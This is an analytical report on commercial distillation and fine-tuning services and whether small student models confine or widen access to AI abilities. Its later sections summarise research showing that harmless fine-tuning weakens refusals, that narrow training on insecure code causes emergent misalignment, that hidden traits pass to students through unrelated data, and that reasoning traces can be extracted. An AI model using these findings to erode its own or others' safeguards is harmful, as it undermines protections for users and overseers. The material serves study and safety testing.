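The earlier price comparison supports this argument for many customers, but partly because of OpenAI's own decisions. The models it lets customers fine-tune all date from April 2025 or earlier, and it charges extra for the fine-tuned versions. A buyer in late 2026 is therefore comparing a new model with prompting to an old model with fine-tuning. A fine-tuned GPT-6 Luna might have beaten both, but OpenAI never offered one to the public.

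Outside developers mostly agreed that demand had fallen. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, said that a few companies with their own machine-learning teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else improves the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

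*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), a developer's blog post, gives a reason to worry about relying on the harness alone. AI companies increasingly train their models to work inside their own harnesses and for a few uses such as coding. The models may then behave less predictably in other people's software, just as customers lose the ability to adjust the weights. The post offers only one anecdote, about a programmer struggling to make a GPT model behave in Pi, an open-source harness. Still, it points to a weakness in OpenAI's argument, because better instruction-following on average does not help a customer whose use differs from those the company trained for.

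### What customers objected to

Customers' first complaint on OpenAI's forum was about wasted money. One asked whether the closure meant losing the money spent on training a GPT-4.1 mini student model. In effect, that money is lost once the base model shuts down, because the customer paid to use a trained model for an unspecified time and never received the model itself.

Others said that prompts could not replace their student models. One user had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to play fictional characters, and found that prompts and retrieved documents did not keep a character's personality consistent. Another worried about accuracy in a specialised profession. Neither posted test results, but the first complaint is plausible. Instructions can describe a label such as "billing" quite fully, but a personality depends on many small choices of wording that are easier to show in hundreds of examples.

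A customer who posted OpenAI's email in the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that the company wanted to save money, and said the closure hurt the main appeal of its services. Someone else guessed that OpenAI was short of computing capacity and might bring fine-tuning back once it had built more data centres. OpenAI has not said this. A shortage, unlike the argument about better prompting, would help explain the hurried dates, but there is no direct evidence of one.

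By October, OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four retiring models, and Luna costs less per token than any of them. This weakens one developer's complaint in May about "huge hikes" in the prices of OpenAI's 2026 models.

Luna may still cost more per answer than its price suggests, because it reasons by default. Digital Matters warns that this can also slow answers and break older software that relies on function calling. If Luna wrote 300 tokens of reasoning for each ticket, the support desk's estimated cost would rise from about $0.06 to $0.21 per thousand tickets, still less than half the $0.43 the desk pays for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI's suggested move is much harder for the character writer than for ticket sorting, which is an easy case.

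### Azure keeps the same students longer

Microsoft does not follow OpenAI's timetable on Azure. In June 2026, Microsoft published these dates:

| Model on Azure | Base model retires | Existing customers can train until at least | Students stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | 14 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
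| o4-mini | 16 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

On this schedule, Azure retires the ordinary GPT-4.1 three months before OpenAI does, but runs students built on it for nine months longer. A host can technically keep offering a student after it stops selling the base model, as long as it keeps enough machines running. Microsoft has decided that this is worthwhile.

Microsoft first offered extended support for fine-tuned GPT-4o models in 2025, saying that some customers lacked the time to retrain and test replacements before the originals retired. In February 2026, it extended training too. Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through their fine-tuned versions. If 500 customers had shared just one trillion tokens, they would have used an average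 of 2 billion each, more than the support desk's traffic over two years. Those figures are more consistent with Voss's picture of a few heavy users than with a general collapse in demand.

OpenAI's own customers gain little by switching to Azure. They cannot move a student model trained at OpenAI, because OpenAI does not release the weights. They would have to train again from the original data, and the later training dates apply only to existing Azure customers. For models close to retirement, Microsoft counts a customer as existing only if the same Azure subscription has already deployed that exact version of the model, so a new subscription within the same company does not qualify.

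For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires. New Azure customers have had no OpenAI model to fine-tune since mid-October 2026, unless Microsoft has changed these dates or added newer models since June. That removes their most obvious way to train a small model on GPT-6's answers.

### Google expands fine-tuning

Google expanded its services during the same months. It opened early access to its Gemini distillation service on 8 May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, one day after OpenAI's closure announcement. On 19 October it made ordinary fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models (3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite). It then let customers serve the tuned models worldwide and reserve capacity for them. In late November it added Gemini 3.8 Flash to the models customers can fine-tune.

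Google would have had little reason to do this if better prompting had made fine-tuning pointless. It may have different customers from OpenAI or more spare computing capacity, and it may also want the customers OpenAI is turning away. OpenAI's decision reflects its own priorities at least as much as a change in what fine-tuning can do.

Google's hosted student models also have retirement dates. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the distillation service's student, stops in the Gemini API on 1 December 2026, according to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of model retirements. From then on, Google will send requests for it to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and charge that model's price.

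Distilled students run on Google Cloud, which is separate from the Gemini API and may keep Gemini 2.5 Flash for longer. Automatic replacement there would not preserve a student, because the distillation job adjusted the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google cannot simply transfer those adjustments to a different model. If Google Cloud stops hosting students based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, their owners will have to run the distillation again with whatever new student model Google offers.

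### What a customer needs to rebuild a student

A customer can replace a lost student model if they kept its training material. The services differ greatly in how much of this material they let customers keep.

| Service | Teacher answers the customer can keep | Student's weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Any it saved itself; stored completions last 30 days | No |
| Azure | Stored completions, but not the finished training file | No |
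| Amazon Bedrock | Those in its own logs, and a sample of the training data | No |
| Google, Gemini service | Apparently none | No |
| Google, open models | The full labelled dataset | Yes |

The prompts are the most valuable part and the easiest to move. The support desk's tickets belong to the firm and its customers, so no AI company's terms stop the firm from having another model label them. The firm's privacy obligations still apply, particularly if it sends the tickets to a new provider. The desk should also keep the exact instruction that went with each ticket, because a student model trained on one wording may do worse with another.

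Test tickets labelled by people are not subject to any provider's terms and work with any model. OpenAI directs Evals customers to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool, and has published a guide to the move. The support desk has little need for either, since its test only checks whether two labels match. A customer with elaborate graders and no copy of them outside the Evals dashboard could lose much more work.

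The desk should also run the old student on the test tickets before 14 January and save the answers. OpenAI advises customers to compare a model's output, speed and cost with its replacement's before switching. After that date the desk could still measure the new sorter's accuracy, but without those answers it could not tell which tickets the old student had handled better.

The teacher's answers are the hardest part to reuse. OpenAI's 2025 terms let the desk train another company's model on Astra's labels, under the exception for in-house classifiers. The same terms cover the old student's answers, since it is also an OpenAI model. The character writer could not use that exception, because the writer's student produces dialogue. If an OpenAI model wrote the training examples, the writer would have to ask OpenAI for permission or argue that a cast of fictional characters does not compete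 with it. The writer could train any company's model on examples the writer composed by hand.

Suppose the desk has saved 5,000 tickets with Astra's labels, and another 500 that its staff labelled for testing. It has two reasonable ways to get an exported student from Google's open-model service. It can fine-tune Qwen 3 4B on Astra's labels, relying on OpenAI's exception, or it can discard those labels, have GLM 5.2 label the tickets again and train Qwen on the results. The second route costs more and may produce worse labels, but it avoids the question of whether OpenAI's terms allow the training. The desk can use the 500 staff-labelled tickets to check whether either student is good enough, but 500 is too few to tell which of two students is better if their accuracy is nearly equal.

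Customers would find it harder to leave the Gemini distillation service. They have their prompts, but the ordinary API cannot provide the raw thoughts their student model trained on, and Google's terms restrict training a competing model on Gemini's answers. A student model built elsewhere would therefore have less to train on than the original did.

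## How far a distilled student is confined to its task

The support desk's ticket sorter starts as a general model, so any change in its other abilities is a side effect of training it on labels. In experiments on similar fine-tuned models, the loss of other abilities ranged from almost none to nearly total. Narrow training can also make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, which is the opposite of what the in-house scheme needs from the models a developer releases.

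### What a training step does to other abilities

Each training step moves the student's weights a short way in the direction that most reduces its loss on the tickets. Let η be the learning rate and ∇L the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. A small step then changes the loss on some other ability by about

ΔL_other ≈ −η (∇L_other · ∇L_tickets)

The product in brackets is positive when the same weight changes help both tasks, so training on tickets also improves the other ability. It is negative when the tasks need opposite changes, and close to zero when they barely interact. To remove an ability, a developer would have to keep the product negative over many training steps, and an ordinary distillation job has no mechanism for doing that.

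Training a model on one task sometimes improves its performance on another. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), researchers trained language models to pick out the names of people, places and other entities in text. Most of the models' general scores changed only slightly, by between −4.33% and +3.04%, but their reading comprehension scores rose sharply. The researchers suggest this is because the answers in that test are often names.

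The damage may also depend on how much of the model the training can change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the adapted version of a weight matrix W_0 as

W = W_0 + (α / r) · B · A

where B and A are thin matrices of rank r and α scales their effect. If W_0 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 adds 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The original weights are still there underneath. Anyone who holds both files can delete the adapter and get the general base model back exactly.

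LoRA often preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers taught BERT, an older and much smaller language model, several tasks in a row. Average forgetting of the earlier tasks was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, although LoRA ended with lower average accuracy (59.5% against 64.5%). But *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found roughly equal forgetting with the two methods. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) concludes that developers cannot predict how much a model will forget from the training method alone, so they have to measure it.

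Customers often cannot choose the fine-tuning method. Google Cloud lists full fine-tuning as the only mode for six of the eight student models in its open-model service. OpenAI does not disclose which method it uses.

### What fine-tuned models keep and lose

Nobody appears to have published a test of a student model's general abilities before and after distillation through a commercial service. The closest evidence comes from AWS's applied science team in China, which fine-tuned Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to classify customer comments, a task much like ticket sorting, using over 16,000 comments and 1,420 categories. *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (AWS News, 2026) reports that full fine-tuning raised the model's F1 score, a combined measure of missed and wrong labels, from 0.387 to 0.554. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell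 from 75% to 47%.

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. The share of real ability that a student has lost is therefore

lost share = 1 − (s_student − c) / (s_base − c)

where s is a test score and c is the score from guessing. For Nova 2 Lite this gives 1 − (47 − 25) / (75 − 25) = 56%. The model lost over half of its measured general knowledge, and nobody had set out to remove any.

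AWS then repeated the training with a mix of one part its own general data to three parts customer comments. MMLU accuracy stayed at 74%, a lost share of 2%, and the F1 score rose by 12 points instead of 17. AWS sells this mixing as a product, Nova Forge, so it had a reason to choose a task on which ordinary fine-tuning does badly. AWS's *Nova Forge SDK series part 2* also reports that an open-source model trained only on the customer data lost nearly all of its general capabilities.

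Other narrow training does far less damage. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) used an adapter to teach Qwen3-8B a specialised programming language. The model's score fell from 76.5% to 73.9% on MMLU (a lost share of 5%), from 92.0% to 90.5% on school mathematics, and from 63.4% to 62.8% on ordinary programming. *TARS* (2026) trained a small vision model on narrow image-recognition tasks, which lowered its score on a general test by at most 2 points from 77.5%.

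Joshi, Srebro and Malach offer training settings as one reason for such different results. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and American bar exam questions, and tracked nine other abilities, including code, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. With settings chosen to balance learning and retention, chemistry training raised the chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered the average of the nine by 1.4. Settings chosen only for the chemistry score raised it by another 2.2 points but lowered the average of the nine by another 7.1. Lower learning rates generally did less damage to the other abilities.

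The bar exam was harder to learn without losing other abilities. Even with the balanced settings, the model gained 23.3 points on the exam but lost 9.9 elsewhere. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) also reports less success with low learning rates. A model trained to label parts of speech from 16 to 256 examples saw its general abilities decay within a few steps. With a lower learning rate, it learned the task poorly and still forgot a good deal.

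A customer who tunes a student only for accuracy on tickets could therefore damage its other abilities without noticing. The usual training records may not show the damage. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and how far the weights moved, and could not tell the damaging runs from the harmless ones by either measure.

### Lost abilities and changed habits

A model that scores lower on a test may still have the knowledge being tested. Joshi and colleagues found most of the damage on tests that require written answers, such as code and mathematics, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. *RAFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern. After ordinary fine-tuning on a specialist subject, models kept 91.2% of their instruction-following score on average, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, hardly changed in the one model tested on it.

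The habit of giving short answers explains some of this. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) found that fine-tuning on new facts lowered scores for instruction-following, reasoning and coding by 35 points on average. The tuned models wrote answers at most half as long as before, and the more an answer's length had changed, the more often it failed. Also training each model to stay close to its own earlier answers to general instructions cut the average loss on five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4.

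A ticket sorter could acquire an extreme version of the same habit and reply "billing" when asked for a Python function. The desk's staff could easily mistake this for confinement, but the student may still be able to write the function if someone rewords the request or retrains it a little.

Training can also leave a model almost unable to write. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give yes-or-no classifications through a separate, added output. After the eleventh pass through the data, the model could produce almost nothing but strings of nonsense syllables. This result may not carry over to the commercial services, which train students to write labels as ordinary text and so keep the text output in use. Destroying a student's ability to write also isn't a promising way to make a safe product, since it damages the student's language in general and doesn't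 target any dangerous ability.

Losing abilities by accident is therefore a poor substitute for deliberately removing them. How much ability the student loses depends on the data, the settings and the model. In most of these experiments, the student remains a general model that has improved at one skill and become somewhat worse overall.

Some students may become more general than their base models. Google recommends its open-model distillation for mathematics, scientific questions and other tasks that need several steps of reasoning, and a student that learns to reason better about one subject may also reason better about others. A customer can also submit prompts on a wide range of subjects. The distillation job would run in the same way, but the student would be a cheaper general model.

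### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can partly undo this even when the new examples are harmless. Researchers had reported the problem by 2023. In January 2024, Stanford HAI warned in a policy brief that customer fine-tuning was "fundamentally at odds" with the underlying models' safeguards.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets, and gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points.

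The change in compliance depended heavily on the type of training data. Training with LoRA on the three datasets of general instructions and helpful answers raised compliance by a median of 15 to 22 points across the main seven models. The other two datasets, which contained school mathematics and medical exam questions, usually changed compliance by only a few points, but mathematics training raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B.

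Ticket labels look more like exam answers than general instructions, so the sorter would probably retain more of its refusal behavior than a student trained to write replies to customers. The desk couldn't rely on this, given the OLMo result. Repeating the training with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points.

Full fine-tuning did more harm than LoRA. With general instructions, it raised Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 3% to between 41% and 71%. Google's open-model service also offers Qwen3-8B as a student, and only with full fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because Google's students learn from GLM 5.2's answers, which may include refusals, and because Cao and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning for their tests. Still, the result is a good reason to check that such a student still refuses harmful requests before releasing it to the public.

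The researchers also looked inside the models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless requests using each original model's internal activity, and then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe still worked in all 138. At the last step before the answer, where refusal normally shows up, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the rest. These models apparently still register that a request is harmful, but refuse less often. (A probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it.)

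*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar explanation and describes the typical harmless dataset as having no harmful content and no examples of refusal. A file of support tickets fits that description, so training on it gives the student no practice at refusing.

### Narrow training and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions, which is different from weakening its refusal of harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect "emergent misalignment".

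Later work has confirmed the effect but suggests it is less uniform than it first appeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, even with LoRA adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible. Researchers still disagree about why it spreads so widely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it affects some questions much more than others, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which ones.

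*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It also reports misalignment from narrow training, but finds it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. The models at first seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but most of that quick recovery came from a difference in the length of the training answers and disappeared once the lengths matched.

This poses little risk to the support desk as long as its labels are mostly right and not deliberately misleading. Distilling a coding assistant is riskier. If the teacher often writes insecure code, the student's training data will contain insecure code, as in the original experiment, though in a much smaller proportion. Checking that the code runs would not remove the insecure examples.

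### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from a teacher's answers even though the answers have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a preference, such as a love of owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student on the lists. The student then often named the same favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this worked as long as both models shared a base model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. In one case, a student's preference for a particular politician rose from 0.06% of answers to 78%, but another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. It is now less clear whether the two models need a shared base. *Subliminal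 Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two unrelated models, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between very small unrelated models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of their Pythia students showed a stronger preference than any control, by a median of 35 points. When the models had different architectures, 14% did, by a median of 2.5 points.

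A teacher and student sold under the same brand may have different base models. In Google's Gemini service, the student belongs to an earlier generation than the teacher, and in its open-model service the two come from different companies. Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Micro belong to one family, but Amazon has not said whether it trained them separately or made one from the other. The base models match most clearly when an OpenAI customer trains GPT-4.1 on GPT-4.1's own answers, perhaps to avoid sending a long prompt each time. Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the effect can occur on a commercial platform, but it is probably weak or absent for most of the pairs on sale.

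### What the providers check

OpenAI screens training files before a job starts. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a harmless file as an "unsafe training file". Another complained that OpenAI had blocked a dataset it had accepted a month earlier.

After training, OpenAI tests the student in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the student from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. This should catch some students whose refusals have weakened badly, although OpenAI does not publish the thresholds. Microsoft also screens the training data on Azure and tests the finished student for harmful answers. If the data fails the screening, the customer pays nothing for the job.

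Both companies also check hosted models while they are in use. Microsoft filters prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and attempts to override the model's instructions, and lets customers adjust the filters. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that look for dangerous requests, currently in biology and chemistry. OpenAI can delay an answer while it checks it, block an individual user, or cut off an organisation that keeps breaking the rules. OpenAI describes this system for GPT-5, so the system may not cover students built on GPT-4.1 in the same way.

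All of these controls screen for harmful content. A student trained to sort support tickets would pass all of them even if it could also write Python, translate Greek and explain tax law. No provider appears to restrict a student to a declared task, and providers hardly ask for one when a customer starts a job. OpenAI requires a base model, a training file and a training method. Google's Gemini service has a free-text description field, which is filled in as "Distillation testing job" in the sample request in Google Cloud's instructions. Those instructions don't mention any safety test of the finished student.

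A customer can also change a student's task later, because OpenAI and Google both accept an already trained student as the starting point for a new training job. For example, the desk could train its sorter on tickets this month and on marketing copy next month.

Amazon encourages customers to keep their students general. AWS's *Nova Data Mixing* recommends that customer data make up 50% to 70% of the training mix in most cases, and warns that at 80% to 90% the model "may lose some general capabilities". The data AWS can add includes planning, mathematics, instruction-following and "responsible AI" data, the last of which might help to preserve refusals. The in-house scheme depends on removing the general abilities that Amazon's customers want to keep.

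The support desk can confine a hosted student fairly well with ordinary software. If its program discards all output except the four words "billing", "outages", "passwords" and "refunds", each answer carries at most two bits, and in practice nobody can extract a recipe or a working program from the student. A provider could enforce the same rule on its own servers for any student meant only to classify. The rule would not confine a student that writes free text or one whose weights the customer holds.

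### How to test whether a student is narrow

Someone could settle much of this for a particular service at modest cost. The test needs a student from the service, its untouched base model, and a control version of the base model trained on the same tickets with labels written by people. The control shows whether any damage comes from the teacher's answers or from fine-tuning in general. Because results vary with the random seed, the tester should train at least three students. Each model then takes three sets of tests:

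- **The task.** Real tickets with labels written by people.
- **General abilities.** Multiple-choice questions as well as written work in mathematics, code and instruction-following. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal) led them to the same training settings as their full set of nine, so a short list may be enough to spot widespread damage.
- **Refusals.** Harmful requests, along with harmless ones that look harmful, since a student that refuses everything isn't safe in any useful sense. With 288 harmful requests and a true compliance rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way.

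The tester should run the general and refusal tests both with and without the desk's usual instruction, because fine-tuned habits can depend on the surrounding text. For example, Nief and colleagues found that subliminal preferences mostly disappeared when the instruction at test time differed from the one used in training.

Where scores fall, the tester should retrain the student briefly on a few hundred general examples and measure again.

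| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| General scores hardly change | The student is a general model with an extra skill |
| Written work gets worse but multiple-choice scores hold | The student has kept its knowledge and changed how it answers |
| Both fall, then recover after brief retraining | Anyone able to retrain the student can get the abilities back |
| Both fall and stay low after retraining | The student is narrow in the sense the in-house scheme requires |
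| Compliance with harmful requests rises | The student is less safe than its base model outside the task |

On present evidence, the first three results are the most likely for general abilities, and the last could occur with any of them. The test is easiest to run on Google's open-model service, because the tester gets the student's weights and can download the original base model for comparison. The coming shutdown at OpenAI leaves little time to run it there.

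## Whether the services keep general models in-house or widen access to them

None of the distillation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google passes all four tests of the in-house scheme, mainly because customers can also get the teacher model's answers directly. The services also do little to widen access, because most of a hosted student model's capabilities were already for sale at a higher price.

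| Service | Does the developer withhold the teacher? | Does the student lack other abilities? | Does the developer choose or review tasks? | Do students replace general models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (existing customers only) | No, its API sells the teacher's answers | Not shown, and unlikely by default | No, it screens only for harmful content | In some products, but nobody loses access |
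| Amazon Bedrock | No, Bedrock sells Nova Pro's answers | Not shown, and unlikely by default | No | Same |
| Google, Gemini service | Partly: it sells the answers but not the raw thoughts | Not shown; reasoning may improve generally | It approves customers but publishes no rule about tasks | Same |
| Google, open models | No, anyone can download GLM 5.2 | Not shown, and the customer can retrain the student | No | Same |

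### What Google holds back

Google's partial withholding is the hardest case to judge. Customers can put almost any question to Gemini 3.1 Pro and read its answer, so they have access to the model's abilities. But Google sells them only a summary of the model's reasoning and withholds the full trace, which is probably better training material.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, explains why the company protects its models' exact reasoning traces. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and that those shown exact traces outperformed those shown high-level summaries. O'Shei does not give the size of the difference. OpenAI worries that outsiders could use traces to build models with offensive hacking skills. In its internal tests,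 attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Gemini service therefore follows part of the in-house scheme, since Google keeps valuable material inside the company and releases only a model trained on it. But withholding reasoning traces does little to stop someone who wants a dangerous answer, because they can use the answer without the reasoning behind it. It mainly hinders people who want to build a competing model, which helps safety when they would have left out the original's safeguards.

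O'Shei points out that hiding reasoning traces also has a drawback. Customers pay for reasoning tokens, and a trace often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Customers who cannot read the trace may take longer to notice the problem.

### When a student replaces a general model

Suppose the software firm has a help form on its public website. If a general model reads the form and writes the replies, visitors can try to make it produce malware or write a school essay at the firm's expense. They can do neither if the student model that sorts tickets reads the form instead and the firm's software accepts only four labels, so using the student there removes the public's access to a general model through that form.

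The change also reduces the risk of accidents. A general model with access to the firm's refund system could do many things nobody planned, while a sorter that can only output a label such as "refunds" can fail in far fewer ways. This is close to what Drexler wanted from AI services.

Distillation does much less to prevent deliberate misuse than to prevent accidents. The risk of accidents depends largely on how many jobs general models do, which student models can reduce. But students don't change who can reach a general model, and the risk of misuse depends more on that.

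### The case that the services carry out the scheme

Commercial services now automate much of what the commenter on *TinyStories* imagined. Bedrock can generate training data and train a small model on it, and OpenAI runs safety checks on its finished students. A developer could follow the scheme with little new technology, but it would have to stop selling the teacher's answers, start reviewing tasks, and check what else its students can do.

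The providers already do not give customers the weights of their best models, so a thief could not steal Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-6.2 Astra by breaking into a customer's systems.

*LIVE*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital's summary of a talk by Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, predicts that only a handful of well-resourced companies will have the largest models, because large models are expensive, while startups will use distillation to make light, specialised ones. This resembles the scheme, but Google sells access to its large models, and the summary doesn't suggest that it should stop.

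The main objection to reading the services as a version of the in-house scheme is that they give customers access to the general model. A support desk, for example, can't start distilling on OpenAI's platform without using that model. When OpenAI launched distillation in October 2024, it let all developers distill any of its models, including o1-preview, its new reasoning model. Under the in-house scheme, developers would have had no access to the general models and no choice of which one to distill.

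Customers also choose the tasks. Even if a developer chose them carefully, the student models would normally keep much of their base model's general ability, so they would not be narrow.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 count against the argument that the services are a first step, and that providers would use narrow students if they had a model too dangerous to sell. In April Anthropic had such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described as the company's most capable to date. Anthropic held it back from general release and gave selected partners the whole general model. In June Anthropic released the model's successor in two configurations. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with some safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

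Anthropic's release of Fable 5 is almost the reverse of the in-house scheme. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, including some about model distillation. Anthropic therefore sells its general model but restricts distilling it into student models. It relies on choosing its customers and filtering their requests, whereas the in-house scheme relies on limiting what the released model can do.

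### Cheaper use of the same abilities

The easiest argument for wider access is cost. At late-2026 prices, $22 buys 5,000 ticket labels from Astra but would buy about 51,000 from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, which lets the desk use AI on far more of its messages.

Google has seen the same effect on a far larger scale. Its Flash models are small, fast general models. According to Search Engine Journal, Dean says their low cost and latency are why Google can run AI in Search at scale.

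However, anyone can use Flash, a general model, without training it, which limits how much of the effect can be attributed to distillation services. Google charged $0.25 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and at least $2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches speedy Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model in preview* (2026). SiliconANGLE suggests that an online marketplace could use Flash-Lite to translate product listings and block listings that break the marketplace's rules. That job resembles ticket sorting, and the marketplace would get most of the saving without distilling a model.

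A distillation service helps with harder tasks. On one very difficult benchmark, Flash-Lite scored 16% and Pro 44.4%, so Pro can do plenty of work that a small model can't do without further training. Google Cloud recommends distillation for such work, including complex coding tasks where the ordinary Flash model struggles. For a company with millions of these tasks a month, a distilled model could bring an otherwise unaffordable project within budget. Each new generation of small models probably reduces the number of such tasks.

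Lower prices could also help scammers commit mass fraud, but the host can still read their traffic and close their accounts. A scammer would be better off running a small open-weight model on a private machine.

### Access that people did not have before

A hosted student mostly gives people abilities they could already have bought. The owner could have sent the same prompts to the teacher and usually received answers at least as good. If the owner offers an app built on the student to people the provider does not serve, that may well break the provider's rules, but the owner could have done the same with the teacher.

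One exception is that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a student might help with a request that its teacher would refuse. But the student would be smaller and less capable, and a customer could also weaken its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, without a teacher. The risk is a reason to test every fine-tuned model, whether or not it was distilled.

A student model may also gain less from its teacher than the word "distillation" suggests. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) describes models that the AI company CTGT trained for financial reasoning. A model trained on its own answers scored the same as one trained on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a more advanced Chinese model. Customers may therefore be paying partly for training in how to use abilities the small model already had. The finding comes from a company that offers AI for finance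 and covers only that subject, so it may not hold for tasks where the teacher knows much more than the student.

CTGT also published the weights of a finance model, as a customer of Google's open-model service could. No provider can control a student whose weights are public, and such students are the best evidence that the services widen access. Even so, this model's teacher, GLM 5.2, was already available for download. The student's advantage is that it is a small Qwen model, which presumably runs on much cheaper hardware than GLM 5.2 needs. Some people who could not run the teacher privately can therefore run the student, with whatever part of the teacher's skill it picked up.

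### Copying through the ordinary API

Distillation is a bigger concern when a company uses it to copy a closed model into one of its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that such copies may have a frontier model's core capabilities without its safety measures. This argument is sound, but it applies poorly to the paid services, because their student models distilled from closed models stay on the provider's servers.

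The amounts of data differ greatly too. The copying that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 involved over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million of them, and that the three companies targeted Claude's agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. A Gemini distillation job can use at most 50,000 prompts with five answers each, or 250,000 answers, which is less than one sixty-fourth of Anthropic's figure. A customer could run more jobs, but every resulting student model would still be on Google's servers.

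The copying has apparently continued with newer models. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the Chinese developers trying to extract its capabilities. Like the earlier copying, this does not depend on a distillation service.

### Price tiers and dependence on one platform

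Commercial motives may explain the services better than either safety reading. A provider wants to charge high prices to customers who need its best model without losing those who have millions of simple requests. Distillation lets it offer the second group a cheaper model, and if that model runs on only one platform, those customers have a reason to stay.

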